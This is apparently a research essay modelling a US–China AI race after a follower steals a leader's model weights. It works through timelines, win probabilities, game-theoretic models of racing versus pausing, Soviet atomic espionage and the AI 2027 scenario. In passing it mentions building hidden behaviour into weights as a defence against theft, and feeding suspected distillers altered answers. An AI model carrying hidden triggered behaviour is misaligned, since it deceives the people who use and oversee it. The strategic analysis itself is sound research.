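OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The agencies list signs to look for, such as accounts that run day and night. They also suggest that developers quietly give suspected distillers altered answers or a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A follower would then have to check the answers it collected, which takes time even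 if they are genuine.

### What a stolen AI researcher is worth

On Levin's central figures, Y needs 18 months to build a model like X's and 20 months for each of the two steps to superintelligence, or 58 months in all. Stealing X's weights cuts this to 40 months. These figures assume that Y can start using the weights at once and that Y, with a fifth of X's compute, takes exactly five times as long as X for each step.

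A fifth is about right if we compare all of China's compute with all of America's. In spring 2025, the United States had about 75% of the performance of the large AI computing clusters in Epoch AI's data, and China had 15%. The data covered only a small part of the world's AI chips, and both countries have built a lot since. But X is a single project. Suppose it controls a third of America's compute, or 25 of those 75 points, while China pools all 15 of its points in Y. Y then has three fifths of X's compute, and a step takes it less than 7 months instead of 20. On these numbers, pooling China's chips would help Y more than stealing the weights.

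Compute also determines how many copies of the stolen model Y can run. Suppose X can run 100,000 copies and Y, with a fifth of the chips, can run 20,000. Y's copies would probably do more than a fifth as much research, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, and bigger teams duplicate a larger share of it. If research speed grows only with the square root of compute, Y does research at 45% of X's speed instead of 20%. If X's 4-month step consists of 3 months of research and a 1-month training run, Y needs 6.7 months for the research and 5 for the training run, or just under 12 months in total. The square root is only a guess, but some discount for duplicated work seems likely, which would make Levin's 20 months too long.

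Y has the finished model, but it still has to acquire the know-how it lacks, including the training code, the data and the record of failed experiments. Suppose this know-how would have taken up half of the 18 months Y needed to build a similar model itself. If the stolen model makes that work five times as fast, a multiplier Banerjee uses as a hypothetical example, the work takes a little under 2 months and the theft saves Y about 16 months. If the stolen model didn't help with this work, the theft would save only 9 months.

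The true value could well be closer to 9 than the fivefold figure suggests. The tasks left to people probably include choosing research directions and deciding which results to trust. X's staff learned to do this while building the model, but Y's staff would have to learn it with a model they didn't build, and they couldn't learn much of it from stolen documents.

Assuming the 2-month delay, Y's total time to superintelligence comes out as follows, in months:

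| Y's position | One step | Both steps, without the theft | Both steps, with the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of X's compute, speed proportional to compute | 20 | 58 | 42 |
| A fifth of X's compute, research speed growing with its square root | 12 | 41 | 25 |
| Three fifths of X's compute, speed proportional to compute | 7 | 31 | 15 |

The theft saves 16 months in every row, but that is 28% of Y's time in the top row and about half in the bottom one, so a stolen copy is most dangerous when the rival already has a lot of compute. The table keeps the 18 months for building a similar model fixed, but a Y with more chips would probably need less time, so the theft would save it less. X needs 8 months on Levin's central figures, so Y is still slower in all three cases.

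The stolen copy also becomes outdated once X has a better model, which on Levin's figures happens 4 months after the theft. By then Y has done a fifth of its own first step and needs another 16 months to match the better model. If Y could steal that model too at that point, it would save those 16 months, almost as much time as the first theft saved it on the same figures. Lasting access to X's systems would therefore be worth far more to Y than a single copy. A stolen copy stays current for longer if X slows down.

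### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a theft of this kind. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of the fictional American company OpenBrain. An AI that monitors the company's network traffic detects the transfer, so the company and the White House learn of it almost at once.

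Agent-2 triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. In the scenario, about half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from growing compute, so tripling algorithmic progress roughly doubles overall progress. China gains less, because it has fewer chips and must use some of them to run the stolen model. OpenBrain also has a clearly stronger model within about a month, much sooner than in Levin's scenario.

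In the scenario, China has 10% of the world's AI compute by August 2027 and the United States has 70%, yet China's AI is only about two months behind. If progress were proportional to these shares, China would have made less progress in the six months since the theft than the United States makes in one month, and would be about five months behind. It stays closer partly because its spies keep sending home American research secrets. The forecast therefore depends on continued spying at least as much as on that one theft.

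As of December 2026, the forecast theft is still two months away, and nothing like it is publicly known to have happened. But the companies' security against states is about as weak as the scenario requires.

### Soviet atomic espionage

The Soviet theft of American atomic secrets gives a historical measure of how much time spying can save. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the employees of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives compress a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. Others handed over plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, data on reactors and a tiny sample of enriched uranium.

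The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet Union two to three years. By that estimate, it would have needed six to seven years without spies, so espionage cut the time by 33% to 43%. The low end is close to the 31% that Y saves on Levin's figures (18 of 58 months). Holloway's estimate is an informed judgement, not a calculation, so the match may be a coincidence.

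Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), doubts that the spies saved the Soviet programme any time. Soviet scientists spent much effort checking and adapting what they received, partly in case it was American disinformation. The programme's leaders had reason to expect execution if the first test failed. Holloway's view seems more plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. But Y would have the same worry about stolen weights, because X could have built hidden behaviour into them in case of theft.

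The Soviet Union still had to do most of the work itself. It had to mine uranium, build reactors and plants, and train thousands of engineers, with help from an official history of the Manhattan Project that the United States published in August 1945. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore to slow others down. The Soviet Union was left with poor ore, so enriching enough uranium for the simpler kind of bomb would have been slow and expensive. Making plutonium was easier, and the stolen design showed how to use it. The stolen information therefore partly made up for a shortage of material. Secrets about more efficient training could do the same for a follower short of chips.

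The comparison with stolen bomb designs fits research secrets better than weights. A country that steals a bomb design still has to make the plutonium, whereas Y can run X's model as soon as it has the chips and software. Unlike a bomb design, the model can then help design its own successor.

Even Gordin accepts that the spies saved the Soviet Union a lot of uncertainty. Its scientists knew that the plutonium design worked, so they didn't have to risk years on one that might fail. Y would likewise know from X's weights that a near-automated AI researcher can be built and exactly how good X's is, but not how long X needs for the next step.

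## How likely is each side to be overtaken?

The overlap between the two sides' ranges of step lengths doesn't by itself show how likely Y is to win. Levin infers from the overlap that Y could easily win, since X might need 8 months for a step and Y only 5. But X sees only a 10% chance that it will need more than 8 months and a 10% chance that Y will need less than 5. If the two sides' luck is independent, the chance of both is 1%. Y's total chance of winning is higher than that, because Y can also win in less extreme cases, for example if it takes 6 months and X takes 7.

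Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.25 to 2.19 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic 0.84 to 1.72 million. These 90% ranges overlap by almost half a million chips, yet Epoch describes Anthropic as almost certainly well behind. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the chance that Anthropic actually had more is about 8%.

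### From ranges to probabilities

Levin gives no probabilities, so the ones below are newly calculated from Levin's intervals. The calculation assumes that the length of each step is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal length can't be negative, and it is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it, which fits a range of 2 to 8 months around a median of 4.

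The middle 80% of a bell curve extends 1.28 standard deviations in each direction from the centre. So when a side is unsure by a factor of two, the logarithm has a standard deviation of (ln 2)/1.28, or 0.54. For a factor of four, it is 1.08.

In a race of one step, Y has a 9% chance of winning. The median ratio of Y's time to X's is 5, so the logarithm of the ratio has a mean of ln 5, or 1.61. Its standard deviation is √(0.54² + 1.08²), or 1.21. Y wins if the ratio is below 1, which means its logarithm is below 0, and 0 is 1.33 standard deviations below the mean.

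The sum of two lognormal times has no simple formula, so the calculation for both steps together has to be numerical. For each total time X might take, it computes the chance that Y finishes both steps within that time, then averages over all of X's possible times. It treats the lengths of all four steps as independent.

Under X's beliefs, the 80% range for both steps is 5 to 14 months for X and 18 to about 145 months for Y. The ranges no longer overlap, and Y wins about 2% of the time. Under Y's beliefs, the ranges are 4 to 29 months for X and 26 to 71 months for Y, and Y wins about 6% of the time.

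Both sides use the same medians, so the gap between 2% and 6% arises because each side is mostly unsure about the other's speed. Y has to be fast in both steps to arrive early, while one very slow step is enough to make X late.

The same method gives Y's chance of winning in other cases:

| Case | On X's beliefs | On Y's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, both at full speed | 2% | 6% |
| Theft, X at half speed | 11% | 20% |
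| No theft, both at full speed | under 0.1% | 2% |
| No theft, X at half speed | 1% | 10% |
| Theft, Y with half of X's compute, both at full speed | 17% | 28% |

In the rows without theft, Y first needs about 18 months to build a similar model. X could then run at half speed for the sake of safety and still believe it had a 99% chance of winning. With the theft, the same caution costs it a risk of 11%. (Whether that is too much depends on what X would lose.)

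These figures assume that the length of a side's first step is independent of the length of its second, which is hard to believe. If Y's staff are very good with the stolen model in the first step, they will probably be good in the second too. In the extreme case, where each side's second step takes exactly as long as its first, Y's chance is 9%, whether we use X's beliefs or Y's. The scenario's estimate of about one in ten comes from this case. If X also runs at half speed, Y's chance is 22%.

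Forecasters run into this problem whenever they add up uncertain parts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many AI chips smugglers have taken to China, splits 2025 into three periods. Drawing each period's volume independently would have made the year's range too narrow, so Epoch added a random factor shared by all three. A shared factor surely belongs in the race as well, so given X's beliefs, Y's chance is somewhere between 2% and 9%.

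X may also be less sure of its own speed than Levin assumes. Levin uses a range of 2 to 8 months for each of X's steps, but the evidence on AI research supports 1.5 to 15 months. If X uses the wider range and all steps are again independent, its estimate of Y's chance of overtaking it rises from 2% to about 8%. X's uncertainty about its own speed therefore matters about as much as the link between one step and the next.

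### When both sides face the same difficulty

So far, X can be unlucky while Y is lucky. Suppose instead that nobody knows how hard the next step is, but it is equally hard for both sides. If speed is proportional to compute and Y has a fifth of X's chips, Y always takes five times as long. If the step is easy, X needs 2 months and Y needs 10. If it is hard, X needs 8 and Y needs 40. The uncertainty is as large as before, but Y never wins. Even if X runs at half speed, Y takes two and a half times as long.

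In practice, both sides probably share much of the uncertainty. Neither knows whether present training methods are good enough, or how soon the easy discoveries will run out. The theft adds to this shared uncertainty, because Y's copies of the stolen model would probably propose many of the same experiments as X's. But a failed training run, a gifted research team or an original idea affects only the side that has it.

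A middle case assumes that all of X's doubt about its own steps is about how hard the steps are, so the same doubt applies to Y. That leaves only X's extra doubt about Y. On X's beliefs, Y's chance of overtaking X then falls from 2% to under 1% if the steps are independent, and from 9% to 4% if each side keeps the same pace throughout.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states whose chances of winning depend on the gap in their capabilities and on technological uncertainty. The outcome is nearly fixed when there is little uncertainty, but with more of it neither state can be sure of winning. For X and Y, this is right when a surprise affects only one side. A surprise that doubles both sides' times does not change their order.

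Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates when a follower overtakes the leader if luck plays no part. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods the leader developed. Diffusion closes about 11% of the gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap shrinks and nothing once the two are level.

In Gan's example, the follower starts 6 months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up because its own research is slow. A leader that keeps moving stays ahead permanently if it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. The leader could therefore cut capability research from 50% of its compute to 0.9% without ever being overtaken. If it cut capability research to 0.5% and spent a quarter of its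 compute on safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. Gan chose these inputs to illustrate a scenario, not to estimate any country's strength.

X has less room to slow down than Gan's leader, because the theft lets Y start from the same model and Y's research is a fifth as fast as X's. If luck played no part, X would stay ahead as long as it put more compute into research than Y, so it could in principle move almost four fifths of its research compute to safety. Once luck matters, X and Y would be about equally likely to win a race at that speed.

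Gan also assumes that research speed grows only with the square root of compute. If that holds for a whole step, including the training run, Y takes about 9 months per step instead of 20. Y's chance of overtaking X is then about 14% under X's beliefs and 24% under Y's. The square-root rule also helps X, because giving up half of its research compute would slow it by only 29%.

### Hidden compute, better algorithms and a second theft

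All of this assumes that Y is known to have a fifth of X's compute. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its figures imply that China had legally acquired or made the equivalent of about 1.2 million more. X might count only those 1.2 million and conclude that Y had a fifth of its own compute. If Y also had all the smuggled chips, it would really have 31% of X's compute at Epoch's median and 47% at the top of its range, which is close to the table's case where Y has half.

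An improvement in Y's algorithms that X doesn't know about would have the same effect as hidden chips. Suppose X thinks there is a 10% chance that Y has a hidden advantage that makes it two and a half times as fast as it looks. X's estimate of Y's chance of overtaking it then rises from 2% to about 4%, and almost half of that total comes from the possibility that Y has the advantage. If X is worried about being overtaken, it should therefore look hardest for signs of such an advantage.

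Y could even close the gap completely by pooling known chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. But AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5 to 10%, and in its scenario China gathers 10% into one national project. If X were a company like OpenAI and Y were that national project, Y would have at least as much compute as X. At equal speeds, Y's chance of overtaking X, on X's beliefs, is about 43%.

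404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, or how much of it they use. AI companies rent much of their compute, and some of the contracts are secret.

Y may also steal from X again. If Y copies X's better model as soon as X finishes it, the two sides start the final step together. Y's chance of winning is then the 9% calculated above for a one-step race, because Y needs to be lucky only once instead of twice.

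### What X knows and what Y can infer

X knows its own compute, methods and failed experiments, and can watch how fast its model improves. Outsiders see little of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of how well AI does AI research and monitoring for signs that progress is accelerating.

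X also learns from how long its first step takes. If the step takes 4 months, X still gives Y about a 2% chance of overtaking it. If it takes 8 months, X raises its estimate to about 4%, or more if it concludes that its second step will also be slow.

Y can give the stolen model research tasks and measure how much it speeds them up. This narrows Y's range for its own steps, but Y also learns something about X, which is running the same model on five times as many chips. If Y could estimate X's steps as well as X can, to within a factor of two, the chance Y gives itself would fall from 6% to under 1%. By testing the model, Y may therefore learn mainly that it is losing, although it would still have to guess X's compute and methods.

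Y also can't learn from the weights what X has done since the theft. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, discusses an August 2026 report that refers to two internal models. Without such a disclosure, a rival might not learn that such models exist.

Six months after the theft, Y should estimate about a 65% chance that X has finished its first step and a 26% chance that it has finished both. If Y is sure that it would notice a superintelligence, and notices nothing, it can rule out that X has finished both steps. There is then still a 52% chance that X has a clearly better model than the one Y stole.

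If a year passes without signs of a superintelligence, Y can rule out the cases in which X was very fast. Y's chance of winning then rises from 6% to about 14%, even if Y has learned nothing about its own progress. This estimate could easily be wrong, though, because X might finish and keep it secret.

Economists have studied research races with the same kind of secrecy. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models two players who privately gather information on whether a new technology is feasible. Neither learns anything from the other's work, so one may fall behind without noticing until its rival publishes, by which time it is too late.

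When a step is equally difficult for both sides, the side that is behind benefits from learning that the other has succeeded. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) discusses an earlier model by Choi, in which one firm's early success always helps its opponent by showing that the stage is easy. That result depends on firms being unable to hide their successes. If they can hide them, then after some point no firm discloses an intermediate success. X could hide its next model by using it only internally, so Y would not learn that it is behind or that the step can be done quickly.

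Even leads that anyone can measure are uncertain. *How far behind are open models* finds that models whose weights anyone can download lag the best closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI finds an average lag of 4 months since January 2026 on its capabilities index. Estimates for released models differ by a factor of two, so Y's factor of four for an X that works in secret doesn't look excessive.

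### Is defeat "easily possible"?

Levin's own numbers imply a 2% chance that X is defeated, so "easily possible" is too strong. About 10% seems fairer once each side's steps are linked or we account for how little X knows about its own speed. "Easily possible" fits much better if X has slowed down, or if Y might have about half of X's compute.

Y expects to lose 94% of the time if X runs at full speed and 80% of the time if X runs at half speed. Stealing X's AI gives Y a small chance of winning, which is largest if X is careful.

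Leaders may not reason from such numbers. Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about a rival's AI, regardless of what it can actually do. If X took overlapping ranges to mean an even race, it would overestimate its risk of being overtaken by a factor of about twenty-five.

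## When does the risk of being overtaken make it rational to cut safety?

If X runs at half speed for safety, its estimate of the chance that Y overtakes it rises from 2% to 11%. Whether slowing down is worth the added risk depends on how much it improves safety and how bad losing would be.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose X values its own safe victory at 1, a safe victory by Y at 0.1 and a disaster at 0. Let *d* be the chance of a disaster, which we assume for now is the same whoever wins, and let *q* be the chance that Y overtakes X. X's expected payoff is then (1 − *d*) × (1 − 0.9*q*).

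At full speed, with a disaster risk of 20%, this comes to 0.8 × 0.982, or 0.786. At half speed the second factor falls to 0.901, so the first has to rise to 0.872 to compensate. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the disaster risk from 20% to below about 13%. Without the theft, slowing down raises Y's chance only from almost nothing to 1%, so cutting the disaster risk to just over 19% is enough. The theft makes the required reduction in risk about ten times as large.

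The next table shows how much half speed must cut a 20% disaster risk for X to break even, as the value of losing varies. In the last column, each side's second step takes exactly as long as its first, so Y's chance rises from 9% to 22%.

| Value to X of a safe victory by Y | No theft | Theft, independent steps | Theft, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 13% | 8% |
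| 0.2 | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% | 19% |

It makes little difference whether X thinks losing is worth 0 or 0.2. X has to find losing at least half as good as winning before the theft stops mattering so much.

The risk of disaster at full speed matters more. With independent steps and losing worth 0.1, the theft means that half speed is worthwhile only if it raises X's chance of avoiding disaster by at least 9% of its value at full speed. If the risk at full speed is 50%, cutting it to 46% is enough. If it is 5%, no amount of safety work is enough, because removing all the risk would raise the chance of avoiding disaster by only about 5%. Half speed can't be worthwhile if the risk at full speed is below about 8%. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, but they use 15% for a wider class of catastrophes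 that includes permanent loss of control. Two leaders who agreed about everything else in the race could therefore disagree about slowing down if one put the risk at 5% and the other at 15%.

X can also slow down by less than half. With equal steps, running at 80% of full speed raises Y's chance of overtaking X from 9% to 13%, which is worthwhile if it cuts the disaster risk from 20% to about 17%. The first small slowdown raises Y's chance less than further slowdowns of the same size, and it probably also improves safety more, since the easiest tests come first.

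The calculation looks very different for Y. Suppose each side's safety work affects only its own AI. The result for X barely changes, because X usually wins, but Y's caution helps only in the rare cases where Y wins. With equal steps, Y has a 9% chance of winning at full speed and 3% at half speed. If both AIs have a 20% risk of disaster, Y's expected payoff from rushing is 0.146. Half speed would give Y only 0.106, even if it made Y's AI perfectly safe. After allowing for X's disaster risk, a victory by X is worth only 0.08 to Y, so Y would rather win with any disaster risk below 92% than let X win.

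### Four kinds of race

Roussel and colleagues work out what two states do when each responds to the other. In their model, each state chooses once between racing and pausing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Despite the name, a state that pauses can still win the race, with maximum safety but a lower chance of winning.

The result depends on four quantities: the capability gap between the front-runner and the laggard, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, and technological uncertainty. Depending on their values, the two states end up in one of four "worlds":

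| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Losing control would cost so much that racing isn't worth it for either |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each wants to pause, but only if the other does |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races | The front-runner is fairly sure to win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
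| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the rival's victory more than a catastrophe |

Their formulas can be applied to two equally capable states, with a safe defeat counted as 0, a safe win as 1, and uncertainty at the lower of the two levels they plot. A state that races while its rival pauses then raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Both states race if the harm from losing control is below about 1.6 on this scale. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states are in the Trust world, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does.

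If uncertainty doubles, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning to only 68%, because the more the outcome depends on luck, the less a state gains by cutting safety. The two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a pause is rational in many more cases.

In the model, more uncertainty also gives a front-runner with a clear lead more to fear, which is consistent with Levin, whose X is afraid because so much is uncertain. With a lead of 0.3 on the model's scale, doubling the uncertainty raises the front-runner's chance of losing a race in which both states make the same choice from 5% to 18%. But it also reduces what the laggard gains from racing, so the laggard pauses alongside the front-runner if the harm from losing control exceeds 1.9, down from 3.9.

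With the values from the break-even example, the laggard races whatever the front-runner does. At the lower level of uncertainty, the front-runner still pauses if its chance of losing an even-handed race is below about 6%. X's chance is 2%, so X pauses and the race is in Subversion. With equal steps, X's chance of losing rises to 9%, so X races too and the race is in Preemption. Whether X should race could therefore depend on how step lengths are distributed, which X has no good way to check. At the higher level of uncertainty, the limit is 18%, and X pauses in both cases. Roussel and colleagues chose the two levels for illustration, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

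Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes on AI strategy, also argues that uncertainty favours restraint. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* lists things a state can't know, including what its rival has stolen, what the rival knows about it, and whether its own intelligence agencies are right. For example, the Chinese hacking operation Volt Typhoon had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Drexler also doubts that better AI would reliably produce military superiority, since new weapons often perform unpredictably in war. No state can then be confident of winning, so each has a reason to look for a safer arrangement.

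Drexler's argument works best against a state that races because it expects to win easily. It is less persuasive for Y, which already expects to lose and has little to give up by gambling.

### When a follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state that is behind will cut corners on safety. Two states gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version makes a state more likely to win, but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely. A state has a reason to wait because once it has fully mastered the technology, it can win without any danger.

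The states value winning at 0, losing at −*e* and a disaster at −1, where *e* is the enmity between them. The break-even values are for an enmity of 0.9.

Enmity strongly affects how much disaster risk the follower will accept. In a simplified version of its choice, the follower will certainly lose if it waits, while gambling gives it a chance *w* of winning and a chance *δ* of causing a disaster. Gambling is rational if *w* × *e* is greater than *δ* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the follower's enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, the follower accepts up to nine percentage points of disaster risk for each percentage point of winning chance. With 0.5 it accepts up to one point, and with 0.3 less than half a point. The full model makes gambling somewhat less attractive, because a follower that waits might also catch up.

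Stafford and colleagues find that a follower far behind gives up, since cutting corners wouldn't win it the race. A closer follower takes the risk of cutting corners if enmity is high. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can now reach the same performance more safely. When enmity is high and the follower is capable, a close race is therefore safer than one with a clear leader. With moderate enmity, the close race is more dangerous, because the follower doesn't cut corners until it has caught up.

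The theft moves Y through all of these positions. Before it, Y is so far behind that rushing gains it almost nothing. The theft gives Y a model as good as X's, but once X has a better one, Y is behind again, now with an AI that can do research. Y is then the capable but frustrated follower that Stafford and colleagues consider the most dangerous. They suggest that followers who had no chance may get one if great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other.

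The follower in the model can deploy what it has at any moment, whereas Y must first build a superintelligence. Y gambles by skipping safety work along the way. If that work would take only a small part of Y's compute, skipping it won't make Y much faster, and the theft adds less danger than the model implies.

The model also implies that safety research can increase the total danger. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if the disaster risk per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the follower waits until it has caught up, and above 20% the leader waits too. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each attempt safer but raise the total danger, because the states would make more attempts. This is less likely when enmity is high, because the states would deploy the dangerous version anyway. For rivals as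 hostile as Levin's countries, better safety methods would probably reduce the total danger.

### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that the threat of extinction doesn't stop the two sides from racing, because a disaster would hit the loser as hard as the winner.

In Tan's model, deploying first costs *I* and wins a prize *V* with probability *π*, the chance that the AI is aligned. If it isn't aligned, each side loses *D* in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, going first is worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, while coming second is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

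Suppose deployment reduces a side's payoff by 1, the catastrophe reduces it by 100, and the AI has an 80% chance of being aligned. Each side rushes if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but the winner's expected payoff is positive only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where both sides race even though each expects a negative payoff.

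The pressure to rush grows if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose X believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and Y's only 70%. Then stopping Y is worth an extra 10 to X, and X would deploy immediately even if there were no prize for winning. Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore makes X hurry more, which is why Tan expects a smaller AI disaster to change little unless it leads governments to change the rewards.

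*D* cancels only when the choice is between leading and following at the same moment. A leader that is well ahead can also deploy later and still be first. Its extra safety work then lowers the chance of catastrophe, and *D* no longer cancels. X is in this position if its chance of being overtaken is 2%. Tan acknowledges that a leader can wait if it knows its rival can't deploy for a long time. The model fits two nearly equal rivals much better, and a theft makes the rivals more equal.

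Tan suggests either sharing the prize or making the winner liable for a catastrophe. Sharing works in the model because an equal split removes any reason to go first. Tan's formula for the necessary liability gives zero when the winner takes everything, but the model's other equations imply a private penalty at least as large as the catastrophe itself. Nobody could collect such a penalty after an extinction, so the developer would have to put up the money beforehand.

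In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a simple rule for when the danger is large enough to matter. In their model, two equal countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to get AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk. A country that keeps the normal pace against an accelerating rival wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

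If the rival keeps the normal pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and in a trust dilemma (also called a coordination game) if it is less.

With *A* = 1, *B* = 0.1 and *x* = 0.2, accelerating is worth 0.27, so a country would do it even if that added a disaster risk of up to about a third. X has much less to gain, because running at full speed instead of half speed raises its chance of winning only from 89% to 98%, which is worth about 0.08. Without the theft, the gain is only 0.01. A clear lead therefore protects against the prisoner's dilemma, but the theft removes much of that protection.

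In this model, once one country accelerates, the other should always follow, because both then face the full danger anyway. That assumption is harsh, since if X is careful and wins, its care should reduce the danger somewhat even if Y was reckless. Abraham and colleagues mention a possible extension in which the danger is greater when both accelerate.

They also model the race over many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. Two countries can then sustain a normal pace by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does, provided that they do better at that pace until AGI arrives. This works when AGI is far off. If AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in each round, the temptation to get it first, relative to the benefits of going slowly, is only a hundredth as strong as it is at 50%. The threat is weaker two steps from superintelligence, because little time is left to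 punish a country that accelerates.

### Is it really a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the assumption that motivates racing, which is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might go to war to prevent its development, losing control of it would be catastrophic, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own country's democracy. A state that understood this would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others to.

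In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. Racing alone brings 2, and holding back alone brings 0. (Their table has the last two values the wrong way round for their argument.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

The result depends on the 10 and the 2. With the break-even values, a side that raced alone while the other stopped completely could expect 0.8, so restraint would be better only if a world without superintelligence were worth more than that. It could reasonably be. If adding the risk of war brings the total chance of disaster to 50%, the present world only has to be worth more than half as much as a safe victory. A leader with high hopes for superintelligence might still value it at less.

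If the only option for cooperation is to slow down together, the race is a trust dilemma for X, but Y has a reason to defect even if it trusts X completely. When both run at half speed, Y's chance of overtaking X stays at 2% on X's beliefs. X prefers this to rushing alone as long as it cuts the disaster risk from 20% to at most 18.5%. Y believes its chance of overtaking is 6% if both slow down and 20% if only X does. Suppose slowing down halves the disaster risk, to 10%. A mutual slowdown is then worth 0.14 to Y, and rushing while X slows down is worth 0.23. Y would prefer the mutual slowdown only if it valued X's safe victory at more than about 0.84, instead of 0.1.

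Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise another objection in *Against Racing to AGI*, which is that winning may not bring a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. It also cites others who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If Y could steal X's superintelligence as it stole the earlier model, coming second would be much less bad.

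This changes the calculation a good deal. A leader who thinks losing is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 0.9 should count it as 0.5. After the theft, X then needs half speed to cut the disaster risk from 20% to only 16%, rather than 13%, to break even. Y also has less reason to gamble. But the objection helps only if leaders believe it. Rendall and colleagues themselves think it very hard to predict how superintelligence would affect international relations, and they warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

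### How people and language models play the race

All these models assume that the players calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a simple race in pairs. In each round, each player chose either a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it.

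Only a player who won or tied risked losing everything. The probability was the share of that player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser kept the small payments from each round. The game therefore strongly rewarded being slightly less careful than the opponent. In a typical race of nine rounds against an opponent who always played safe, a player who also did so would share the prize, while one unsafe move would win all of it. Even with the 90% maximum, that move would carry only a 10% risk of losing everything.

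The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither turned out to be true. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their opponent. The odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. People who started with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later.

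The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out the first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the effect disappeared or reversed. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again on new players.

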